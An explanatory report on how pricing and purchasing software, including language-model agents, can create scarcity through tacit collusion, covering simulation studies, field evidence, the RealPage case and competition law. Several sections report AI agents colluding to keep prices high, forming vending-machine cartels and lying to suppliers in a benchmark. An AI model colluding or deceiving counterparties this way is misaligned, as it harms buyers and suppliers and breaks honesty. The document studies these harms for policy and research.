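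Scheduling software can also harm the people whose time it schedules. A shop that does not know how busy Saturday will be can roster extra staff and pay for some idle hours. Or it can save on wages by using software that keeps staff waiting until the forecast is more certain, then adds or cancels shifts at short notice, which shifts the uncertainty onto workers.

A worker's time is another supply that cannot be stored. A shop that can cancel shifts for free is in effect booking that time speculatively. Suppose its scheduling software cancels a six-hour shift the same morning, saving the shop $90 in wages. The worker loses the $90, may already have paid $40 for childcare, and can no longer sell those six hours to another employer.

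## How pricing agents keep prices high and supply low

A pricing agent can leave buyers short by keeping prices high, even if it doesn't order, hoard or book anything. If all the sellers of a product charge more than they would if they competed with each other, some buyers stop buying and the sellers supply less. Economists call these prices supracompetitive.

### The units that nobody makes

Suppose several firms make the same product at a cost of $20 a unit. If they offer Q units in total, they can sell them all at a price of

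> P = 100 − Q

If the firms compete on price, they undercut each other until the price falls to $20, and customers buy 80 units. If they act like a single monopolist, they choose Q to maximize their joint profit, (P − 20) × Q. This equals (80 − Q) × Q, which is highest when Q is 40 and the price is $60.

| | Competition | Joint monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $20 | $60 |
| Units sold | 80 | 40 |
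| Sellers' profit | $0 | $1,600 |
| Buyers' gain | $3,200 | $800 |
| Total gain | $3,200 | $2,400 |

The buyers' gain is the most they would have paid for their units minus what they did pay. Collusion between the firms reduces this gain by $2,400. The sellers get $1,600 of that, and the other $800 goes to nobody, because it is the gain buyers would have had from the 40 units that the firms no longer make. Each of those units was worth more to some buyer than the $20 it would have cost to produce.

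This is a scarcity externality, because the sellers' decision halves the supply and the buyers bear the loss. It is harder to notice than a drug shortage at a hospital, because the high price brings demand down to match supply, so no seller runs out and nobody has to ration. A buyer who would have paid up to $50 doesn't order, so a firm that looked for shortages by counting unfilled orders would find none.

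Sellers can reach the same result by choosing how much to sell. In the experiment by Yao and colleagues described in the last section, two language-model agents cut their use of a shared facility from 5 units each to 3.75. If the agents were two sellers in one market, the same cuts would reduce supply from 10 units to 7.5 and raise the price from 5 to 7.5. Cooperation that relieves crowding in a shared facility would therefore create scarcity for buyers in a market.

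When sellers offer several products, they can also divide the market, with each seller concentrating on a different product. Each product then has one dominant seller, which can hold back supply. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) reports that language-model agents divided the market when they chose how much of each product to supply.

### How an algorithm learns not to undercut

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, showed that simple algorithms can learn to keep prices high without an agreement, messages or any instruction to cooperate. Competition law mostly targets explicit agreements, so it may not cover prices set this way.

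In the simulation, two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 to make. In each period, both choose a price at the same time from a list of 15. Because the products are not identical, a seller that charges slightly more than its rival keeps some customers, so even competing sellers charge about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge about $1.92.

Each seller uses Q-learning, an old method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a row for every pair of prices that the sellers could have charged in the last period, and a column for every price it could charge now. The table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the total profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After each period, the algorithm updates the one cell it has just used:

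> new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this period + δ × best estimate in the new row)

The learning rate α sets how quickly new experience replaces old. The discount factor δ sets how much future profits count. In the main experiment α is 0.15 and δ is 0.95, so a dollar of profit in the next period counts as 95 cents. The algorithm normally charges the price with the highest estimate in its current row. It also tries prices at random, constantly at first and then less and less often.

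The last term in the rule lets the algorithm learn how a price cut affects later profits. Suppose both sellers charge $1.78. Under the simulation's demand formula, each earns $32.30 for every 100 potential buyers. If one seller cuts its price to about $1.60 while its rival stays at $1.78, it earns $35.50. But if both charge $1.54 in the next period, each earns $25.00. The seller that cut its price gains $3.20 in the first period and loses $7.30 in the second, with more losses until prices recover. After enough repetitions, the cell for cutting the price holds a lower estimate than the cell for keeping it the same, and the algorithm stops cutting.

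Calvano and colleagues found that pricing algorithms can learn to punish a rival's price cut without being programmed to do so. They let the algorithms settle on prices, then forced one to cut its price for a single period. When the settled price was $1.78, the rival responded by charging about $1.54, however large the cut had been, and the algorithm that had made the cut charged slightly more than that. The punishment usually ended within five to seven periods, and it made the cut unprofitable more than 95% of the time.

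To measure how far the sellers had moved from competition towards monopoly, Calvano and colleagues used the formula

> profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

"Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion" (Calvano et al., 2020) tests pricing agents in a simulated market and measures their profit gain, which is 0% when profits are at the competitive level and 100% when they are at the monopoly level. The gain ranged from 70% to 90% across 10,000 combinations of learning settings. In the main set-up, it was 85% with two sellers, 64% with three and 56% with four. It fell below 60% when another firm kept entering and leaving the market at random.

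The algorithms learned to compete when punishment could not work, so a failure to learn that undercutting pays does not seem to explain their high prices. When the discount factor δ was 0.35, so that later profits counted for little, the profit gain was only 16%. The gain was also small when the algorithms had no memory of past prices and so could not respond to a price cut.

Other algorithms can reach high prices without punishing rivals. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) describes earlier work in which algorithms that learn only from the prices they charge can stay close to monopoly prices. In that work, algorithms that also calculate what every other price would have earned compete instead. A likely reason is that an algorithm that rarely tries a low price may not learn that it is more profitable. A regulator who forces a price cut and watches for retaliation could miss these high prices,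 even though they harm buyers just as much.

### Would a firm use an algorithm that learns this slowly?

With typical settings, the algorithms took about 850,000 periods to settle. If sellers changed their prices every five minutes, that would take about eight years, and they would charge random prices for much of the early part.

Slow learning may not prevent pricing algorithms from colluding. Calvano and colleagues found that prices began to rise long before the algorithms settled, and a firm could do most of the training in a simulation. They tested how well such training carries over by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The profit gain dropped from 85% to about 20%, because each original pair had found its own way to coordinate. It then recovered to somewhat below its earlier level in less than a tenth of the original training time. Newer methods may reduce the learning time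 further. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) analyses a more advanced class of algorithms that learned to collude much faster, though only in some runs.

Calvano and colleagues found that a smart rival would have little room to exploit such an algorithm after training, when the algorithms' strategies earned at most 1.2% less on average than the best possible reply. Algorithms that are still learning are probably easier to exploit. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a review, mentions an experiment in which a faster learning method exploited a Q-learning rival instead of colluding with it.

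The result also may not apply outside the simulation. According to the survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), Q-learning algorithms that explore enough do not collude, and learned collusion broke down when researchers moved the algorithms from their training environment to a different market. The survey also found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing. The experiment is therefore good evidence that collusive strategies can arise without anyone designing them, but we can't infer much from it about how often firms' software colludes.

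### Language models in the same market

A language model has already learned about business from its training text, so a firm can use it immediately. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024, updated August 2026), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used.

Each run lasted 300 periods. Each period, an agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profit for up to the last 100 periods, wrote down its plans and insights for the next period, and then set a price. The agents could not send messages and were not told the demand formula or that their rival was software. Their top priority was the user's long-run profit, and the instructions did not mention cooperation, retaliation or price wars.

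Fish and colleagues tested two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs each. Both told the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The first added that the agent should not "take actions which undermine profitability". The second suggested risky or aggressive options for gathering data and noted that pricing below the competitor typically leads to more sales.

Prices were above the competitive level with both versions. They were much higher with the first, sometimes higher than a monopolist would charge, and the sellers' combined profit was close to the monopoly level. The information in the second version does not seem to explain the difference, because agents with the first version also correctly answered, when asked, that undercutting a competitor sells more.

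A manager could easily write the first version without meaning to raise prices, because it only forbids actions that lose money. A compliance team searching the instructions for any hint of collusion would find none. This makes it hard to regulate pricing agents by their instructions alone.

### Avoiding a price war

To find out why one harmless sentence mattered so much, Fish and colleagues examined the plans that the agents wrote. Of 88,419 sentences, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of these were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. About 60% of the 221 came from agents given the first version of the instructions.

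That is only one sentence in 400, and the agents might have written such sentences without acting on them. Fish and colleagues therefore went back to an early period in each run and replaced the agent's plans and insights with a sentence, taken from another run, that advised against starting a price war. The agents then set substantially higher prices, so what an agent writes about price wars does affect what it charges.

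It is less clear that the agents were responding to the threat of retaliation. All three sentences that Fish and colleagues inserted also directly advised the agent not to cut its price sharply or not to keep undercutting its competitor. An agent that followed this advice would charge more whether or not it expected its competitor to respond.

The prices themselves fit the idea of punishment better. When one agent cut its price, the other tended to follow, and the response faded over several periods, much as it did with Q-learning. The response was stronger with the first version of the instructions.

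GPT-4 is now an old model, and findings on newer models differ. Fish and colleagues got similar results from GPT-5.2 at a high level of reasoning. But in tests by the consultancy Keystone, two agents running on OpenAI's o3-mini came down to the competitive price within 500 to 700 periods, while agents running on the older GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggests that smarter models are less likely to overcharge.

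Both results could be right, because Fish and colleagues stopped their main runs at 300 periods. If agents changed prices once a day, buyers would still overpay for more than a year before o3-mini's prices became competitive.

### When one seller is impatient or sees less

Coordination should be unusually easy for two copies of one model with the same instructions. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the sellers differ.

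They started from a standard argument about when it pays to undercut. In the example at the start of this section, suppose two firms share the monopoly, so that each sells 20 units at $60 and earns $800 a period. A firm that charges a cent less takes the whole market and earns almost $1,600, but only once. If its rival responds by charging $20 from then on, neither firm makes any more profit. Undercutting does not pay if the firm's discount factor δ is at least

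> (profit from undercutting − profit from colluding) / (profit from undercutting − profit from competing)

The threshold here is (1,600 − 800) / (1,600 − 0), or 0.5, so a firm that values next period's profit at less than half of this period's will undercut.

The rival also has to notice the price cut. If it does so with probability ρ, the threshold in this example becomes 1/(1 + ρ). The threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.67 if the rival misses half of all cuts, and to 0.91 if it misses nine out of ten. Both firms have to be above their thresholds, so one firm that is impatient or cannot see its rival's prices may be enough to end the collusion.

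Keppo and colleagues then ran the experiment in the same simulated market, mostly with a small open model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. They made an agent patient by writing a discount factor of 0.95 into its instructions, or short-sighted by writing a factor of 0. They made the agents' data unequal by hiding the rival's past prices from one of them. They ran each condition 10 times. A run ended after 1,000 periods, or earlier if the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods.

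The last column of the table is worked out from the demand formula, assuming that both sellers charge the average price.

| | Average price | Above competitive price | Buyers served out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both short-sighted | $1.47 | 0% | 94 |
| Both patient | $1.80 | 22% | 82 |
| One patient, one short-sighted | $1.62 | 10% | 90 |
| Only one sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% | 92 |
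| Larger and smaller model, both patient | $1.78 | 21% | 83 |
| Joint monopoly, for comparison | $1.92 | 31% | 73 |

A price only 22% above the competitive level gave the two patient agents a profit gain of about 90% on the measure that Calvano and colleagues used. The agents reached that price after 195 periods on average, while Q-learning needed hundreds of thousands. Twelve of the 94 buyers who would have bought at the competitive price went without.

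Both differences that Keppo and colleagues predicted would weaken collusion did so, and the direction of the results is clear even with only 10 runs each. But the differences were extreme. The short-sighted agent was told to ignore the future completely, which few firms would want, and in many online markets everyone can see everyone else's prices. Smaller differences between firms would probably lower prices less, and even these large ones did not bring prices down to the competitive level.

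Prices also stayed high when the pricing agents differed in ability. When Keppo and colleagues paired their usual model with one less than half its size, prices took more than twice as long to settle but ended up almost as high. The smaller model followed the price the larger one set.

Pairing a language model with a Q-learning algorithm kept prices lower. The two never settled on a common price, and prices stayed 2% above the competitive level if the Q-learning algorithm had stopped learning and 8% above if it was still learning. Keppo and colleagues think the two kinds of software could not interpret each other's signals. However, Fish and colleagues report that their results hold when firms use different kinds of pricing agents, so the effect on prices evidently depends on how the agents differ.

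### More sellers

Keppo and colleagues also ran markets with three, four and five patient agents. They report prices 36%, 11% and 3% above the competitive level, respectively, and conclude that having more sellers breaks up collusion.

These figures probably understate the harm. They all seem to compare prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers, but competition between more sellers would push the price lower. The table instead uses the competitive price that the demand formula gives for each number of sellers, assuming nothing else in the market changed.

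| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $1.80 | $1.47 | 22% |
| 3 | $2.00 | $1.37 | 46% |
| 4 | $1.63 | $1.33 | 23% |
| 5 | $1.51 | $1.31 | 15% |

By this measure, buyers fared worst with three agents, whose price of $2.00 is exactly what a monopolist with three products would charge. Prices fell with a fourth and a fifth seller, and the five agents never settled on a common price. But the figure for five agents is the lowest price any of them charged in the last period, averaged over the runs, and it was still well above the competitive price.

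### Rivals that take advice from the same model

If competing firms all ask the same AI model what to charge, they may end up coordinating through its answers. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) analyses this possibility mathematically, using two sellers who can each charge a high or a low price. For example, a seller's profits could be as follows:

| | Rival charges high | Rival charges low |
|---|---|---|
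| Seller charges high | 3 | 1.5 |
| Seller charges low | 3.5 | 2 |

Whatever the rival does, a seller earns 0.5 more by charging the low price. But both sellers earn more when both charge the high price (3 each) than when both charge the low price (2 each).

Both sellers ask the same language model for a price and follow its advice. In each round the model leans towards high prices with probability θ and towards low prices otherwise. The price it recommends to each seller matches that lean with probability ρ. From time to time the provider retrains the model on the results. Retraining raises θ if sellers who charged the high price earned more on average than those who charged the low price, and lowers it if they earned less.

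When θ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, a seller who gets the high recommendation usually has a rival who got it too. Sellers with the high recommendation then earn 2.73 on average and those with the low one earn 2.27, so retraining makes the model recommend high prices more often. The comparison is misleading because charging the high price still reduces a seller's earnings by 0.5. Sellers with the high recommendation earn more only because their rivals usually received the same advice. When ρ = 0.7, the two sellers' recommendations agree less often. Those with the high recommendation then earn 2.37 on average and those with the low one earn 2.63, so retraining moves the model towards low prices.

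Cao and Hu prove that high prices can last only if ρ is above

> (1 + √((2 − r)/r)) / 2

where r is half of what each seller earns when both charge high. Here r is 1.5 and the threshold is about 79%. Above the threshold, the outcome depends on where the model starts. With ρ = 0.9 and plenty of data at each retraining, a model that starts with θ above about 8% ends up at 92%, and one that starts below 8% ends up at zero.

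Firms tend to raise ρ without thinking about competition. They want the same question to get the same answer every time, so they turn down the randomness in the model's output. Retraining less often also makes collusion more likely for models that start above the lower limit, because larger batches of data make a chance run of results less likely to push the model back towards low prices.

All this depends on the provider training on what each seller charged and earned, which many firms would refuse to share. In the experiments by Fish and colleagues, prices were high even though the providers did not train on the agents' queries, so language models can collude without such feedback. Cao and Hu have identified another way collusion could arise, but we do not yet know whether it happens in practice.

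*Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, a later version of the paper, adds that prices become more competitive if sellers use different AI providers or follow the advice less closely. *Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) uses a different mathematical model and reaches a similar conclusion, that consumers are worse off the more closely firms' pricing algorithms agree. Sellers that share pricing software could all be too expensive at the same time, just as wholesalers that share forecasting software could all run out of stock at the same time, as described earlier.

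### Cartels among vending machines

Unlike the agents in these pricing experiments, those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, can talk to each other. Several agents run vending machines at the same location for a simulated year, buy their stock from suppliers by email, and try to make as much money as possible.

Agents formed cartels in several of these tests earlier in 2026. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined a cartel in each of its six games, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). In another test, an agent sold stock at a large markup to a rival that had run out. The agent profited from the shortage, but its sale also restocked an empty shelf, whereas a cartel makes things worse for every customer.

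The three newer models, Claude Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and xAI's Grok 4.7, did not collude. Andon Labs, which published its results on 24 September, had each model run a machine alone six times and then put all three into four games against each other. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of the four games without colluding and finished with $10,530 on average, compared with $8,094 for Opus 5.5 and $7,930 for Grok 4.7.

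Four games are too few to show that these three models rarely form cartels. If they formed one in a quarter of games on average, there would still be a 32% chance of seeing none in four games. The evidence is stronger for Opus 5.5 than for the other two, because its reasoning shows that it noticed the opportunity and turned it down.

All three models deceived their suppliers. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model had the true figure in front of it or had clearly made the number up. Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda when it told a new supplier that it paid $1.00, and the new supplier matched the invented price. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for and sold stock it had promised to withdraw. Grok wrote a policy of hiding duplicate shipments into its notes.

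A lie about prices mostly moves money from the supplier to the buyer. A hidden duplicate shipment can also cause a shortage, because the supplier's records still count goods that are already in somebody else's machine. The supplier may then promise those goods to another customer.

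## Pricing software in real markets and the law on it

The experiments in the last section used simulated customers. Two studies, one of German petrol stations and one of online sellers, test whether pricing software also keeps prices high in real markets.

### German petrol stations

Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a government office in real time. Pricing software became widely available to them in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) used these records to estimate how the software affected margins, the gap between a station's price and the wholesale price.

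Nobody publishes a list of the stations that use the software, so the researchers looked for sudden changes in how stations set prices. Two of them describe the method in a shorter article with the same title (Clark and Ershov, 2023). The researchers tracked how many times a day each station changed its price, how quickly it responded to competitors, and how strongly it reacted to crude oil prices and to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these four measures shifted within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

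A station that buys pricing software may also have a better manager, who could raise its margin anyway. The estimate is therefore based on how many of a brand's stations had adopted the software, as a sign that headquarters was promoting it. A decision at headquarters should have little to do with conditions at any one station. By this method, adoption raised margins by about 15%.

Stations without local competitors did not earn higher margins after adopting the software, as they should have if it raised margins just by predicting demand better. In areas with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and they were then almost 40% higher than in areas where none had.

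In an earlier draft, Assad and colleagues (2021) found that in areas with two stations, margins did not change when only one station adopted the software. When both did, margins rose by 3.2 cents a litre, but only after about a year, which would fit the software needing time to learn. Stations also became more likely to match a competitor's price cut with an immediate cut, but no more likely to follow a price rise.

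The draft used three measures instead of four, counted about 30% of stations as adopters, and put the average rise in margins at 9%. The average therefore seems to depend a good deal on how the researchers identify adopters. The estimate for areas where every station adopted changed less, from 38% in the draft to almost 40% in the final version.

Faster price cuts lead to higher prices because a station gains less from cutting first when its rival responds quickly. Suppose two stations each sell 1,000 litres an hour at a margin of 10 cents, and so earn €100 an hour. If one cuts its price by 2 cents and its sales rise to 1,500 litres an hour, it earns €120 an hour until its rival responds. If the rival takes ten hours to respond, the station gains €200. If the rival's software matches the cut within five minutes, the station gains less than €2 and then earns only €80 an hour for as long as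 both prices stay down, so it does better to leave its price alone.

### Online sellers

Pricing software can also start price wars. *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* (Musolff, 2025) found that online sellers who started using automatic repricing tools cut their prices by about 17%, and that market prices fell by almost 10%.

Companies that make these tools responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise a seller's price to encourage competitors to follow. When a seller adopted one in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, market prices eventually rose by 11.4%. If both changes happened to the same $100 product, its price would fall to about $90 and then rise to about $101. Resetting was still relatively rare, but Musolff's mathematical model suggests that prices could rise much further if more sellers used it.

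Both studies suggest that the effect of pricing software depends on what competitors do. Neither can show what a firm intended, because the price records would look the same whether a station owner bought the software to soften competition or just to save time. Clark and Ershov say they know of no direct evidence of anticompetitive behaviour by the firms in their study. They also could not tell whether neighbouring stations used the same software, which matters a good deal in law.

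These studies tell us little about language models. The German records end in 2018, and Musolff studied repricing tools whose makers had designed the strategy. The evidence that language models keep prices high or divide markets still comes from simulations, such as a small test by Jain and Kiran (2025), in *Is the Next Antitrust Problem the Prompt to an AI Agent?*

### RealPage and American rents

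The best-known legal dispute over pricing software concerns RealPage, a Texas company whose software gives landlords daily rent recommendations. Landlords can easily look up the rents that competitors advertise, but not the rents those competitors' tenants agreed to pay. According to ProPublica, prosecutors alleged that RealPage combined this private data from competing landlords and used it to recommend rents to all of them, and that this helped landlords compete less and charge more.

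One allegation was that landlords accepted empty flats to keep rents up. Suppose a landlord has 100 flats and can let 97 of them at $1,500 a month or 93 at $1,600. The higher rent brings in $3,300 more a month but leaves four more flats empty. This is a scarcity externality, because the landlord gains while four households have to look elsewhere. The higher rent pays off only if competitors also charge more, because the landlord would probably lose many more tenants if they stayed at $1,500.

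RealPage denied wrongdoing. Its chief executive, Dirk Wakeham, said the software helps landlords make "informed, independent decisions", as quoted in National Mortgage Professional's *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*.

RealPage settled with the US Department of Justice in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Fortune, 2025). A judge has since approved the deal, WSOC-TV reports. The deal requires the company to stop using competitors' private data to recommend rents and training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026).

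Renters had also sued RealPage and about 50 large apartment owners and operators. A court approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to an October 2026 filing described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settlements cover people who, at any time between 18 October 2018 and 21 November 2025, paid rent on a home in a property licensed to use the software. The court did not decide who was right, according to the official settlement website, *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)* (Angeion Group).

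Other claims continue. A group of state attorneys general may proceed against RealPage and three landlords, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026).

In *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing*, the law firm Taft expects landlords to carry on "mostly with business as usual". That may understate the change, since RealPage can no longer use the private data at the centre of the case. But landlords can still take advice from the same software, and the model by Cao and Hu in the last section suggests that shared advice can keep prices high even if sellers exchange no private data.

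### Agreement and independent adaptation

Competition law usually prohibits agreements to raise prices, not high prices themselves. The main US provision is Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, under which a plaintiff has to show what courts call a "conscious commitment to a common scheme". A firm that watches a competitor's public prices and adjusts its own is generally acting lawfully, even if both end up charging more.

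Courts can infer an agreement from indirect evidence. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, set out the rules in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel rooms at Atlantic City casinos. Besides similar pricing by competitors, plaintiffs need signs of coordination, such as a motive to fix prices or conduct that would make no sense for a firm acting alone.

Guests alleged that the hotels sent private data on prices and occupancy to a software company, Cendyn, and charged its recommended rates about 90% of the time. Lawyers call such an arrangement a hub-and-spoke conspiracy if the competitors (the spokes) also agree with each other through the company in the middle (the hub).

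The guests also alleged that rates rose while occupancy fell. Foley & Lardner's *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims Against Atlantic City Hotel Casinos* (2026) explains that this supported an inference of collusion. A hotel with more empty rooms would normally cut its rates, and a casino hotel has an extra reason to because it earns most of its money from gambling.

In July 2026 the court allowed the case to proceed. A different appeals court had rejected a similar case about Las Vegas hotels in 2025, involving the same software company. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) argues that the decisions are largely compatible. The Las Vegas plaintiffs had dropped their claim that the hotels agreed with each other, and they did not allege that the software shared one hotel's private data with others. The Atlantic City court also decided only that the allegations, if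 true, could amount to a conspiracy, so the guests still have to prove them.

This approach would not cover the German petrol stations if each had bought its own software and the programs had learned from public prices that undercutting was unprofitable. Drivers would pay more, although nobody had agreed to anything. Clark and Ershov write that adopting such software independently would not break competition law in most countries. MacKay and Weinstein (2022), in *Dynamic Pricing Algorithms, Consumer Harm, and Regulatory Response*, go further, arguing that common pricing algorithms can raise prices even without collusion.

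One proposed remedy is to test pricing software in simulations and flag programs that punish price cuts. But a competitive seller would also match a competitor's cut quickly. A regulator would need to look at how prices develop over many rounds, since a single matching cut could be either punishment or ordinary competition.

### What the law covers by late 2026

California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to any "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more persons use and that draws on competitor data to influence a price or commercial term. The competitor data need not be private. The state's petrol market regulator, the Division of Petroleum Market Oversight, quoted the new rules in a letter to fuel sellers, *Assembly Bill 325, effective January 1, 2026* (2025).

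The law has two prohibitions. The first bars using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an illegal agreement, which was already largely unlawful. The second bars anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person into adopting its recommendations, and it does not mention an agreement. A software company that punished hotels for overriding its prices might violate the second prohibition.

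The law also makes it easier to bring a case. A complaint only has to show that an agreement is plausible, and need not rule out that the firms acted independently. Winning a case based on an agreement still requires proof that one existed.

According to Pillsbury, the commercial terms covered by California's law include availability and output, so the law could also apply to shared software that recommends how much to supply. Paul Weiss' *California Restricts Use of Common Pricing Algorithms* explains that the law does not affect firms that use their own pricing tools. It therefore does not help drivers if each petrol station's own software learns to avoid undercutting the others.

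New York passed its law before California did, but New York's law is narrower. According to *AB 325 and SB 763*, by Adams James, Ohana and Ziser Smith, it covers software that sets residential rents, while California's covers algorithms in general.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) set out its position in March 2026 in *AI and collusion*. The statement explains how existing law applies to four situations:

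| Situation | The CMA's position |
|---|---|
| Firms agree on prices and use software to carry out the agreement | Clearly illegal |
| Firms exchange sensitive data through shared software | Can be illegal, even if the exchange is indirect |
| Firms use software that reacts predictably to competitors | Illegal if it amounts to an agreement or "concerted practice" |
| Advanced AI learns to coordinate by itself | A possible risk, with no separate rule stated |

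A concerted practice is coordination that falls short of a formal agreement. The CMA may also be able to act without proving an agreement or a concerted practice, by investigating a whole market and imposing remedies. The Sherman Act's rule on agreements provides no such way to deal with independent software.

The CMA also advises firms to test how the wording of a language model's instructions affects the prices it sets, and to consider telling it explicitly not to collude. The CMA has extended its leniency policy to firms that report exchanging sensitive data through a shared algorithm.

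### The case for algorithmic pricing

Pricing software can reduce scarcity as well as cause it. A hotel that notices on Tuesday that Friday's rooms are selling slowly can cut its rates in time to fill them. Software also saves staff time, which may help smaller sellers compete. The CMA adds that markets may work better when prices respond quickly to changes in supply and demand, including supply chain disruptions.

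A higher price can also bring in goods during a shortage. Suppose a storm leaves a town with 60 generators, priced at $500, and 90 people who want one. A dealer in another state could send 30 more, but each costs the dealer $450 to buy and $150 to deliver. The dealer would lose $100 on each generator at $500, but would make $100 if the price rose to $700. Software that raises the price within an hour gets the generators sent sooner.

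This works only if somebody can supply more. After the 2024 hurricane, a higher price for IV fluid could not have reopened the flooded factory overnight. Until other supply arrived, it would mainly have determined which hospitals got the remaining bags, and the richest hospitals might not have had the patients with the greatest need.

Some field evidence supports the benefits. Musolff found large price cuts when sellers first adopted repricing tools, and Assad and colleagues found in their 2021 draft that the highest prices fell at stations without local competitors. Fisher (2025), writing for the American Antitrust Institute, argues that such price cuts are short-lived and give way to higher prices. Musolff's study doesn't support so general a conclusion, because the later increase came from resetting strategies that few sellers used. The conclusion fits Assad and colleagues' German study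 better, since margins there rose once all the stations in an area had adopted the software.

The argument about shortages is still largely untested. The German study measured prices and margins, and Musolff measured prices, so neither shows whether software brought in more goods when supply was short.

One way to tell a useful price rise from a harmful one is to check whether more stock is going unsold. In the generator example, the price rises because the town is running out of generators. In the Atlantic City case, the guests allege that rates rose while more rooms stood empty. Higher costs could also raise prices and leave more rooms empty, so a regulator would have to check costs too.

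## Counting other buyers' shortages in the agent's objective

Competition law does little for hospital B in the earlier example, because its shortage came from another buyer's order rather than a seller's price. A more direct remedy is to make hospital A's agent count hospital B's loss against the order. But a purchase affects other people in many ways, and the developer has to decide which effects to count.

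### Higher prices and real losses

Almost every purchase makes other buyers slightly worse off by raising the price. Suppose buyers take 10,000 units of a product a week at $10 each. A new buyer then orders 100 units, and the price rises to $10.10. Sellers make 50 more units and the existing buyers take 50 fewer. The existing buyers lose about $1,000, nearly all of it because they pay 10 cents more for each unit they still buy. The sellers gain about $1,000 because they receive that extra 10 cents. The existing buyers valued the 50 units they gave up at no more than $10.10 each, and the new buyer was willing to pay that much. The purchase therefore moves money between people without wasting anything.

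Economists call a loss that comes only through a price change a pecuniary externality. If the new buyer's agent counted the other buyers' $1,000 loss but not the sellers' $1,000 gain, it would treat each of its 100 units as doing $10 of harm, which equals the purchase price. It would pass up many purchases that do no net harm.

The gains and losses do not always cancel out. When a supplier rations its goods, the price does not rise, so hospital A can take a unit that will probably sit in a cupboard. Hospital B then loses 50 for lack of it, and nobody gains that 50. Market power also causes waste. If sellers charge $60 for something that costs $20 to make, as in the earlier pricing example, every sale that a further price rise prevents wastes at least $40.

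A price rise can also do real harm when buyers had no way to insure against it. A clinic might be willing to pay a little every year to avoid a ruinous drug bill in a bad year. Without such insurance, it loses the money when it can least afford to. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) state this point in their title, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract, such as an insurance policy, that pays out only if a particular event happens.

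Some buyers cannot pay for what they urgently need. If a patient has $50 for a dose of a drug and a company will pay $60 to use it in a product test, the company gets the dose. This is efficient by economists' usual measure, so counting the patient's loss is a judgement about fairness.

These exceptions are very common. In *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (1986), Greenwald and Stiglitz separated the price effects that cancel out from those that do not. They found that when people have imperfect information or cannot insure against every risk, there is almost always some tax that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Their 1984 working paper, *Pecuniary and Market Mediated Externalities*, applies the same framework to markets that ration by queue.

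A developer needs evidence of a real loss in the particular market where the agent buys before charging the agent for price rises. Nearly all markets have imperfect information, so that alone does not justify a charge for every price rise, and a proof that some helpful tax exists does not establish how large it should be.

### The memory-chip shortage of 2026

Data centres for AI use the same kinds of memory chip as phones and PCs. The research firm IDC estimates that AI orders and supply agreements account for about half of the world's memory capacity (Gangwar, 2026, *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more*). IDC expects the average phone price to rise by 28.7% in 2026 and shipments to fall by 14%, or about 180 million phones. Firms placed these orders, not AI agents, so the shortage is no evidence of how agents behave. But an agent buying for a data centre would affect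 phone buyers in the same way, and its developer would have to decide how much weight to give that effect in the agent's objective.

Much of the effect is a transfer of money from phone buyers to memory makers. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue from flash memory, which phones use for storage, was about five times what it had been a year earlier, although makers shipped only 14% more of it (Choi, 2026, *Q3 2026 NAND Revenue Jumps 23% to a Record*). The average price therefore more than quadrupled. Even the missing phones may not be a waste if the memory went to somebody who valued it more.

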